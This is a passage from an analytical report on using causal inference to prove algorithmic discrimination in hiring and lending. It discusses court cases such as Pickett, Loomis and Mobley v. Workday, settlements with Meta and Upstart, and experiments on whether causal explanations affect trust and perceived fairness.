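In the first case, assigning people to groups halves the measured gap and raises the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold. Using probabilities makes the error larger. In the second case, assigning people to groups doubles the measured gap, while using probabilities gives the right answer. The expert therefore has to know whether the program responds to race or to address before she can choose a method, but that may be what the court wants her to find out.

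Using inferred race in a causal model creates another problem. An expert looking for a direct effect of race would want to compare Black and white applicants from the same area, but if she inferred race from area alone, she will have given everyone in an area the same race. Using surnames as well reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Pickett, Loomis and Ewert

Binkyte and colleagues use three cases to illustrate how courts deal with programs that outsiders cannot inspect. All three come from criminal justice or prisons, and they give a more mixed picture than the paper suggests.

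In *Pickett*, prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case used TrueAllele, a program that analyses complex DNA samples. Binkyte and colleagues report that independent experts said it would take up to 8.5 years to reverse-engineer the program, and that the court relied instead on general expert opinion about its reliability. Neither claim matches the ruling. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the estimate came from the prosecution's expert, a co-founder of the company that made the program. He calculated how long it would take to read 170,000 lines of source code at ten lines an hour.

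The appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. It noted that outside reviews had found errors in two similar programs, one of which New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. TrueAllele's makers had offered the defence a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and imposed an automatic $1 million fine for breaching the agreement. Experts in hiring cases might face similar terms, so the usefulness of a right of access depends heavily on what the protective order allows.

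In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had considered a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis objected that the formula was secret and took his sex into account. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they receive written warnings about the scores' limitations and do not let the score determine the sentence. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the "but for the algorithm" test, but it relies on the judge's own account rather than a comparison of decisions made with and without COMPAS.

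In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the psychological and statistical risk assessments that the Canadian prison service had used on him. The service had known for years of concerns that the tests might be inaccurate for Indigenous people, but had not investigated properly. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that the tests were biased to establish this breach. The court rejected his constitutional claims, including one of discrimination.

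These cases give little support for a new causal test in employment law. The right of access in *Pickett* rested partly on a criminal defendant's constitutional rights, which a rejected job applicant cannot invoke. *Ewert* depended on a statute about prisoners' records, but it shows how a legal duty to test can spare a claimant from having to prove bias.

### Getting the analysis into court

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and properly applies to the facts. Relevant factors include whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate and how widely experts accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* standard, which requires that the method be generally accepted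 in its field. New Jersey applied that standard in *Pickett*.

Causal inference as a discipline should pass either standard, since medical researchers use it routinely. A particular causal graph is easier to challenge, because the data may fit several graphs equally well. New audit methods are easier still to challenge. Binkyte and colleagues have tested theirs only on simulated data, so nobody knows how often it is wrong about real employers. They suggest using simulated data when a company withholds its records, but acknowledge that such data cannot establish causation. Simulated data would help an expert decide which records to request.

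Courts have long dealt with a related problem, regressions that omit relevant variables. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service claimed that it paid them less than their white colleagues. Using a regression, their expert found that in 1974 Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees with the same education, job title and length of service. A lower court rejected the regression because it did not include every measurable factor that might affect pay, such as differences between counties. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that omitting a variable normally affects how persuasive a regression is, not whether it is admissible, although some regressions may be too incomplete to admit.

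Later courts have drawn that line in different places. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an employer that objects to a missing variable must show that including it would weaken the evidence of a disparity. But in *Bickerstaff v. Vassar College* (1999), the same court upheld the exclusion of a regression that left out professors' teaching and service, which were among the college's main criteria for promotion.

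*Sobel* helps an expert who uses a causal graph. If an employer objects that she has ignored experience, she can ask the employer to show that experience differs enough between the groups to matter, and can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how large that difference would have to be. *Bickerstaff* is a warning to include every factor the employer demonstrably used unless she has a good reason to omit it, such as evidence that the factor is itself biased.

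A 2023 amendment to the federal rules may make judges stricter about expert evidence. The side presenting an expert must now show that the expert's evidence more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable application of the expert's methods. The committee behind the amendment criticised courts that had left such questions to the jury. *Bazemore* remains good law, but an employer has a new argument for excluding a regression or causal model with an important gap.

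European courts generally have no equivalent of *Daubert*. The equality directives leave the assessment of evidence to national courts, and their recitals expressly mention statistics as a way to prove indirect discrimination. Courts in Europe are therefore less likely than those in the United States to exclude an expert's analysis before hearing it, but the expert is more likely to lack the data needed to do it.

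### Could algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that an expert can test a program for discrimination without understanding its code. A manager may lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know, but an expert can find out how a program treats applicants by changing one detail of an application and running the program again. On this view, the 8.5 years it might take to read the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, would not prevent a discrimination claim, though reading code may still be the best way to find a programming error.

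Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that scores applicants, the screener, from the program that builds it, the trainer. With the trainer and its data, an expert can investigate where a disparity comes from. Suppose a company where managers have tended to give women smaller accounts trains a screener to predict salespeople's revenue, and the screener selects men ten percentage points more often than women. The expert could retrain the screener to predict revenue relative to the size of each person's accounts. If the gap fell to four points, six of the ten would be due to the company's choice of what to predict. The expert could then change the inputs or the sample of past employees to see how much each contributes. Any gap that remained might reflect disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

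These experiments suit disparate impact claims, because they change the employer's practice rather than an applicant's sex or race.

The argument depends on record-keeping. Kleinberg and colleagues say that companies must store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Current rules require much less. The AI Act will require vendors and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a log of decisions is not enough to retrain a program.

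Hiring software has also changed since 2019. An employer may now ask a general-purpose language model, which nobody trained specifically to predict job success, to assess CVs. The employer has no training data to hand over, and the developer's may include much of the public internet. An expert could still run the model on altered CVs if the employer kept its instructions to the model and the developer still offers the same version.

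## Have shared measures or causal evidence reduced litigation?

If a shared causal model helped people resolve discrimination disputes, there might be fewer suits, faster settlements, narrower disagreements between experts or fewer appeals. To test this, a researcher would have to compare disputes in which both sides used the same model with similar disputes in which they didn't.

No study appears to have tested whether shared measures or causal evidence reduce litigation, partly because there is little to compare. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, report that causal measures of disparate impact lack validated methods and case studies. Nobody has shown how to calculate these measures so that they would both withstand legal scrutiny and support a claim for specific damages.

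Even with more cases, a simple comparison could mislead. People who are willing to cooperate are more likely to agree on a model, and also more likely to settle without one:

shared model ← willingness to cooperate → settlement

A court could avoid this problem by choosing at random which pairs of experts must draw up a joint causal graph.

The number of suits is also hard to interpret. There has been little litigation over hiring software so far, and experts think this is partly because many applicants don't know when employers use it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In April 2025 President Trump told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. So a fall in federal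 cases after that date would not mean that disputes had become easier to resolve.

### Fifteen enforcement actions

Chien and her co-authors looked for American cases alleging that a real algorithm had discriminated. They searched the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis for documents that repeatedly mentioned algorithms alongside discrimination or bias, and reviewed all 88 results, some of them duplicates. Because those databases miss many lower-court and agency records, they also searched Google, government websites and a decade of Federal Trade Commission actions. By May 2025 they had found 15 lawsuits, regulatory actions and complaints to regulators.

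The paper's main table lists 13 of these cases. Six had settled, one had ended in a finding of no deliberate discrimination, and the other six were still pending.

Causation mattered in these disputes, but the paper doesn't describe anyone using a causal graph in them. In the Apple Card inquiry, New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the card's lending software disadvantaged women. The bank identified the factors, such as income, debts and missed payments, behind each decision that customers had complained about. The regulator then used regression analysis, found no unlawful discrimination and closed the inquiry. A causal graph would have made it clearer which of those factors the regulator was treating as legitimate.

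The most direct causal evidence came from a woman who applied to the tutoring company iTutor, whose software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, she applied again after being rejected, with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. This was in effect a but-for test, and it was easy because the software applied a fixed age limit, which is much simpler than a score based on hundreds of inputs. The EEOC sued in 2022, and the company settled the following year.

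In a Massachusetts case, renters argued about a causal path in ordinary English. They objected that SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, relied on credit histories, which tend to be worse for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that poor credit was a weak reason to reject someone with a housing voucher, because the voucher guarantees the landlord a monthly payment. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders.

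Chien and colleagues identify five problems that make such cases difficult:

- **Less discriminatory alternatives:** several models may be equally accurate but produce different disparities, and investigators lack an efficient way to find the better ones.
- **Cascading bias:** a biased score can feed into other programs, as credit scores do in tenant screening.
- **Measuring disparate impact:** an investigator has to connect the gap to the challenged practice and estimate the harm it caused.
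- **Information barriers:** companies may hand over incomplete records, or people may not know that an algorithm assessed them.
- **Missing data on protected groups:** estimates of race based on names and addresses introduce errors.

Causal analysis could help trace bias from one program to the next and connect a disparity to a practice, but it cannot replace missing records.

The 15 actions provide little evidence about whether better measures prevent litigation, because the search could find only disputes that had already reached a court or regulator. If a company and its critics agreed on a measure and resolved their dispute privately, the search would probably miss it.

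### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. The department had alleged that Meta's software used characteristics such as race and sex to determine who saw the ads. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a "variance reduction system".

The system compares an advertisement's eligible audience, everyone who could see it under the advertiser's settings, with its actual audience, the people to whom Meta shows it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 38% of the impressions, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from names and locations using a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding that protects users' privacy.

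The settlement did not initially include numerical targets. If Meta's system had failed to satisfy the Justice Department, the agreement would have ended and the case would have gone to court. In January 2023 the department announced the agreed targets. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance to ten points or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and for estimated race in 81.0%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would check compliance, and a court would supervise the agreement until June 2026.

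The two sides chose the targets after they settled, so the agreed metric cannot be the reason they settled. But it may well have kept them from returning to court.

The results for users were less impressive. Researchers led by Basileal Imana tested the system from outside in 2025 and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. They also pointed out that Meta could meet the targets by showing an advertisement to fewer members of the favoured group, without showing it to anyone new.

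Variance is a disparity measure, so the settlement is only indirect evidence about causal models. Starting from the eligible audience does involve a causal judgement, since it leaves out any imbalance due to the advertiser's own settings. But the measure does not explain the remaining gap. Women might see fewer housing advertisements because Meta's software predicts that they are less likely to click, or because other advertisers bid more for their attention. Meta had to reduce the gap in either case, so it and the Justice Department did not have to agree on the explanation, which probably made agreement easier.

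The agreement covered only housing. In December 2022 the group Real Women in Trucking complained to the EEOC that Meta's software also discriminated by sex and age when delivering job advertisements.

### Upstart's lending model

Upstart, an online lending company, uses machine learning to assess borrowers and has considered where they went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

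Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It carried out three kinds of test:

1. It checked whether any of the model's inputs acted as a close proxy for a protected attribute.
2. It compared approval rates using impact ratios, and compared the groups' average interest rates.
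3. It looked for alternative models that would reduce any disparity and still predict repayment well.

The monitor found a disparity in approval rates that disadvantaged Black applicants. It also found alternative models that would have reduced the disparity, but Upstart argued that they were not viable because they were less accurate. The monitor thought that a loss of accuracy within the margin of uncertainty for the original model's performance should not rule out an alternative. The final report described an impasse between the two sides.

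Suppose a lender compares pairs of borrowers, one who repays and one who defaults. Its current model ranks the one who repays higher in 70% of pairs, with a margin of error of one percentage point. An alternative does so in 69.5% of pairs and raises the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.86. Under the monitor's approach, the two models would count as equally accurate. The lender could reply that its best estimate is still a half-point loss in accuracy, which might be expensive across thousands of loans.

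The monitor's impact ratios, like Meta's variance, measured disparity. Using a causal model to divide that disparity into paths would not have settled the argument between Upstart and the monitor, who would still have had to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce the disparity.

The Upstart monitorship is modest evidence for shared measures. It gave critics access to a private company's model for more than three years without a lawsuit. However, Upstart had agreed to cooperate before the monitor began its tests, so the measures may not be what prevented a lawsuit.

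### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case against Workday has a causal question at its centre, but the court has so far ruled mainly on other matters:

| Date | Question | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Can a software vendor be liable for employers' hiring decisions? | Yes, if it acted as their agent; the claims of intentional discrimination failed |
| May 2025 | Can applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together? | Yes, provisionally |
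| March 2026 | Can job applicants bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law? | Yes |
| June 2026 | Does California law protect applicants who live elsewhere? | Yes, if the vendor's alleged misconduct took place in California |
| July 2026 | Can Workday appeal the ruling on the age law immediately? | No |

The March ruling rejected Workday's reliance on two appeals courts that had read the age law differently, according to HR Dive. The most recent decision, in July, held that an early appeal would not bring the case closer to an end (Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)). These disputes are mostly about who can sue whom and under which law, so the two sides would still have had to argue about most of them even if they had agreed on a causal graph in 2023.

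The June ruling also allowed a claim about proxies for disability to go ahead. One plaintiff alleges that hiring software can recognise signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and mark people down for them, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In causal terms:

disability → gap in employment → score

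The judge dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The causal question is clearest in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Judge Rita Lin expected evidence about the whole group to help show how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. If the software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, Workday would not be liable for the result.

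In September 2026 the applicants asked to bring their other claims as a class action. They argue that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, so the software may reproduce past bias (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications.

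Workday replied in November and also asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, on which the court has not yet ruled. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of these people. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

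Causal analysis could help with some of the remaining disputes but not others:

| Disputed issue | What causal analysis could add |
|---|---|
| Did the software assess a particular applicant? | Nothing, because this depends on company records |
| Do its scores affect whom employers interview? | An estimate from employers that turned a feature on or off |
| Does a disparity come from the algorithm or from the employer's preferences? | A test of the same applications under different employers' settings |
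| Does the software penalise gaps in employment? | A test that changes only the gap |
| Is such a penalty justified? | Evidence on whether gaps predict job performance, but the court must judge whether that is enough |
| Was Workday the employers' agent? | Evidence of how closely recruiters follow the scores, but the court must decide what makes someone an agent |
| Would a particular applicant have got the job? | Usually only a range of probabilities |

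Workday has already compared employers, and says that the applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because most applications fail anyway. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday and employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 6% per application, her chance of receiving no offers after ten independent applications would rise from 43% to 54%. A few hundred reports of rejection would be unlikely to reveal that difference.

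An expert could do better by comparing how the gap between younger and older applicants changes at the two kinds of employer. Let G be that gap in interview rates:

Effect of the feature = (G after − G before, where employers turned it on) − (G after − G before, where they did not)

If the gap grew from two points to five at employers that turned the feature on, and from two points to three at the others over the same period, the estimated effect would be two points. This assumes that the gap would have grown by the same amount in both groups without the feature. Workday could object that employers tend to turn the feature on when they receive too many applications to handle, and that this volume might itself disadvantage older people.

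The expert would also have to estimate applicants' ages. Judge Lin suggested using details such as graduation year to identify people who should receive notice of the case. But some applicants left out signs of their age, so an analysis based only on people who gave a graduation year might miss those most worried about age discrimination.

Workday has also published figures on HiredScore Spotlight, one of the challenged features. *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports an analysis by the consultancy Secretariat, commissioned by Workday, of outcome rates across demographic groups. These are disparity measures, like those used for Meta and Upstart.

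### Fewer trials, more claims

A standard model from the economics of law helps to explain why better evidence could reduce trials without reducing litigation overall. Let J be the amount at stake, p₁ and p₂ the claimant's and the employer's estimates of the chance that the claimant will win, and c₁ and c₂ what each would spend on a trial. The claimant will accept any settlement above p₁J − c₁, and the employer will pay anything up to p₂J + c₂. They can settle if:

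(p₁ − p₂) × J ≤ c₁ + c₂

Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $150,000. The claimant thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, while the employer puts it at 20%. She wants at least $450,000, but the employer will pay no more than $350,000, so they go to trial. If a shared causal analysis moves their estimates to 45% and 35%, she will accept $300,000 and the employer will pay up to $500,000, so they could settle for any amount in that range.

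The same analysis may encourage other people to sue. An applicant who thinks she has a 10% chance of winning $1 million will not spend $150,000 on a trial. If the analysis raises her estimate to 40%, suing becomes worthwhile. An analysis that finds no effect could persuade her not to sue.

Evidence sometimes leads to claims. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union over mortgage decisions in 2023 relied partly on a regulator's research using data that lenders must publish by law. At iTutor, the second application gave the EEOC strong evidence of age discrimination. Chien and colleagues want better tools to strengthen enforcement, so if researchers follow their advice, cases may well increase.

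Two sides can also use the same method and still disagree sharply. Both experts in the Harvard admissions case used regression but never agreed on whether to include the personal rating, and each arrow in a causal graph would have given them something else to dispute. Upstart and its monitor had agreed on much more than the Harvard experts and still reached an impasse over accuracy.

Expensive causal analysis raises the cost of a trial, which in the economic model makes settlement more attractive once someone has sued but also discourages people from suing. If only employers can afford a causal expert, the number of suits could fall even though discrimination has not. A study of shared models should therefore record how many people drop good claims because of the cost, as well as how many sue and how quickly they settle.

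## Do causal explanations increase trust?

Most people rejected by a hiring or lending program never sue, so they will not see the evidence an expert might give in court. A causal explanation might still give them, and the professionals who oversee the program, better reasons to trust it. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring trust, which is the willingness to rely on an algorithm, and perceived fairness, which is the belief that it made a decision fairly. A shared causal language also has to help data scientists, lawyers and regulators understand one another. Neither measure captures this, since people can distrust a program because they understand it well.

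More trust is not always an improvement either. Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 of a program's recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. She decides correctly when she accepts a sound one or rejects an unsound one:

| | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | All accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Reassuring explanation | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
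| Revealing explanation | 66 | 4 | 70 | 82 |

The reassuring explanation increases her trust in the program but makes her decisions slightly worse. The revealing explanation doesn't change how much she trusts the program overall, but it makes her much better at judging when to trust it. A survey that measured only her level of trust would wrongly favour the reassuring explanation.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted more of an AI's advice when it came with explanations, but became no more accurate (cited in Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*).

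### Tools that draw a causal graph

Silva, a research tool from 2020, runs a causal discovery algorithm on a dataset and displays the graph alongside five fairness metrics. Its developers compared it with AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit that reports metrics without a causal graph. Thirty university students, half of whom knew something about machine learning, looked for bias in the Adult income data with one tool and in the Berkeley admissions data with the other. They rated Silva 0.90 on average and IBM's toolkit 0.29, on a scale from −2 (not useful at all) to 2 (very useful).

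The students also found bias more accurately with Silva. The researchers used the F-score, which combines the share of a student's findings that are right with the share of the real biases she finds:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Students' average F-score for identifying sources of bias was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with IBM's toolkit, and students without a technical background benefited from Silva too. For comparison, a student who names four sources of bias, three of them real, and misses three others has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F-score of 0.6.

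However, the researchers had to decide the right answers in advance, and they treated it as settled that the Berkeley admissions showed no sex bias. A student who judged the path through choice of department unfair would have been wrong by this standard, although the fairness of that path is open to dispute.

Besides providing a causal graph, Silva lets users regroup the data and test their own ideas, which IBM's toolkit does not. Three of Silva's developers, Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, later studied how people use such tools and found that exploring the data encouraged users to form and test hypotheses. Some of Silva's advantage may come from this freedom to explore. The original Silva study did not measure trust.

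*D-BIAS* (2022) describes a tool that lets users edit a causal graph, and reports a study that measured trust, among other things. Users can weaken or delete an arrow they think represents an unfair influence, and the tool generates a new dataset without that influence. Ten volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, tried this tool and an automated one that removed bias at the press of a button. The automated tool was a mock-up that always matched the best results D-BIAS could achieve, so any difference in the ratings had to come from how the tools worked.

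The volunteers rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and how well they understood it, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. All these differences were statistically significant, though eight of the ten volunteers already trusted AI in general. They were also rating their trust in a tool for correcting data, so the result is little evidence of whether a rejected applicant would trust a hiring program.

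The developers' demonstration gives good reason for caution. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. Deleting three arrows from sex to other characteristics, such as working hours, cut this 19-point gap to six points. Strengthening two arrows instead widened it to 37 points. A user can therefore remove or add bias with the same graph. Two volunteers worried about what a prejudiced user might do. The developers suggest choosing users carefully and checking the tool's log of changes. The log would show who deleted an arrow, but someone would still have to judge whether deleting it was right.

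### Loan officers and data scientists

The study most relevant to the question of a shared language took place at an Italian bank. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists to find out how they investigate fairness. The researchers then built a prototype around a causal graph and tested it in one-hour sessions with eight loan officers and nine data scientists.

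In the workshops, loan officers and data scientists started from different ideas of fairness. Loan officers mostly thought about individuals, especially whether an applicant could afford the loan. Data scientists preferred metrics that compare groups, and one of them asked how anyone could decide that two people were similar. Yet both saw the value of a causal graph. One data scientist noticed that gender affected decisions through the credit risk level, and said the bank would have to decide whether to accept that influence. Under the proposals for a shared causal language, a data scientist would pass this question to a lawyer.

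Everyone who tested the prototype found the causal graph intuitive. Both groups were more interested in exploring the relationships between variables than in the fairness metrics, which they did not fully trust or understand. This offers some hope that a diagram might reach people who struggle with a table of metrics.

The loan officers found the vocabulary harder. Four of the eight struggled with "sensitive feature", the prototype's name for characteristics such as gender and citizenship, and often took it to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. Five had trouble with "target", the outcome a model predicts. In a discrimination case, confusing a protected attribute with an important input would be a serious mistake. During the workshops, another loan officer asked, "if we don't want gender, we can remove it?" Removing it would leave gender's indirect effects in place, so a diagram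 that people find easy to read can still mislead them.

People may also use a graph to confirm what they already think. One loan officer believed from experience that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, and described the graph as "like a confirmation". A graph that an algorithm had drawn wrongly could have given the same reassurance.

Nakao and colleagues did not measure trust or compare the causal graph with another display. They held separate workshops for loan officers and data scientists and tested the prototype with one person at a time. Their results suggest that both professions can use the same graph, but they did not test whether it helps one understand the other.

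### "If" and "because"

Other experiments have tested short explanations of single decisions instead of graphs. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared two kinds. An app might tell a driver that he was under the alcohol limit "because he drank on a full stomach" (which they call a causal explanation) or that he would have been over it "if he had drunk on an empty stomach" (a counterfactual one). Both describe the same causal link, and neither requires a causal model.

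In their first experiment, 177 people used either the alcohol app or an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. They read 16 of the app's decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. People found the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but these did not help them predict the app's decisions any better. According to Celar and Byrne, Warren and colleagues had earlier found that counterfactual explanations also raised trust without improving predictions.

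The gap narrowed in a second experiment, in which 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual explanations agreed more often with the app, which was correct, but only when the outcome was good, such as being under the limit. When the outcome was bad, explanations using "because" led to more agreement. In both cases, the more effective explanation was the one that mentioned the danger. A rejected job applicant has had a bad outcome, so it is unclear whether a counterfactual would help her more than a plain statement of the reason.

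Celar and Byrne then reversed all of the apps' decisions and explanations, so that, for instance, drinking less put someone over the limit. People who used the alcohol app noticed that something was wrong, and rated its explanations as less helpful than those of the chemical app. Their predictions matched the alcohol app's decisions only 42% of the time, compared with 52% for the chemical app, where guessing would have done about as well. Nobody could have known that the chemical app's explanations were wrong, because the app was fictional. But a judge who hears two experts disagree about an unfamiliar algorithm may have much the same difficulty telling whether an explanation is wrong.

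More recent work casts doubt on the benefits of single-value counterfactuals, which earlier studies had supported. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested four conditions in which people worked with an AI that estimated house prices: no explanation, a list showing how much each feature mattered, a counterfactual with a single value, and one with a range of values. Participants also chose whether to estimate a price themselves or leave it to the AI, which measured trust through their behaviour. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation.

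### Perceived fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people to judge invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- how much each input counted for or against the person
- what would have had to be different to change the decision
- a similar past case
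- statistics about people in the same demographic groups

In one study, 325 people were split into five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair people thought the decisions were. It mattered more to another 65 people, who saw all four kinds applied to the same decision. They tended to rate the process as less fair when the explanation cited a similar past case than when it described what would have changed the outcome.

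This difference affects how the result applies to discrimination disputes. A rejected applicant usually receives at most one explanation, so its form may hardly affect her sense of fairness. A court hears rival explanations of the same decision, so a clear counterfactual might persuade it more than a comparison with one other applicant would, whether or not the counterfactual is better evidence.

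People who said they understood a decision process were more likely to call it fair (a correlation of 0.40), but that does not prove that understanding it made them think it was fair. In interviews with 19 other people, some objected to any judgement based on statistics about others, which one described as "reducing a human being to a percentage". A causal graph estimated from thousands of other applicants would be open to the same objection.

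Explanations can also lower perceived fairness for good reason. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and found 23 defendants whose prediction would change if only their recorded race changed. They showed 160 online workers a mixture of these and ordinary cases, with the same four kinds of explanation for both. The workers rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair. Telling them that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race exposed the problem most effectively.

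It did so only for people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and the explanation did not trouble them. The finding is somewhat fragile, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these prior opinions. Still, it fits the earlier point that identifying a cause does not settle whether that cause is acceptable.

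The paper's wording is also a small example of why the professions need clearer terms. Dodge and colleagues call these 23 cases "disparate impact", but a prediction that changes when only the defendant's race changes is much closer to disparate treatment.

### Do warnings about bias lead to fairer decisions?

Daish and colleagues tested whether explanations can improve people's decisions, instead of asking people how they felt. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias by ethnicity. The researchers gave defendants of each race and sex the same set of criminal histories, so participants had no statistical reason to favour one group.

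Participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone. But most of that improvement may have come from the AI's recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. Adding the charts to the recommendations made decisions only marginally fairer, although it also improved performance on the task.

The bias levels in the charts came from a random number generator, so participants could not have used them to work out which recommendations were biased. Perhaps the charts only reminded them to be careful, which would explain why bias by sex also fell when the charts were only about ethnicity. If a reminder is enough, an employer could get the same benefit without an accurate causal model. The experiment also shows that people may act on a convincing display of bias even when it isn't based on any measurements.

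### Would the results hold in court?

These studies mostly tested students and people recruited online, along with staff from one bank. None tested judges, lawyers, jurors or regulators. A judge has more time than an online volunteer and hears an opposing expert challenge the diagram, but a juror may know no more about causal graphs than the loan officers did.

Most of the decisions were also hypothetical or affected someone other than the participant. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites the objection that hypothetical scenarios leave out much of what matters when people use real systems. Someone who has just lost a job may react differently to a counterfactual than someone paid a few dollars to rate it.

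Researchers could test whether a persuasive but wrong causal diagram misleads people. The simulated lender of Kareem and Çeliktaş would make a good test case, because deleting one arrow from its graph hid the lender's penalty for women. Researchers could show some mock jurors the correct graph, some the false one and some only the approval rates. If those who saw the false graph trusted the lender more than those who saw no graph, the diagram would have misled them. The same experiment could test whether a warning label, such as the "unresolved" label on a Causal Card, makes people more cautious.

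Testing whether professions understand each other would require a different design. A lawyer and a data scientist could study the same case separately, both using a causal graph or both using a table of metrics, and then each write down what the other still needed to decide. If pairs with the graph gave matching answers more often than pairs with the table, that would be evidence of a common language, even if they trusted the program less.
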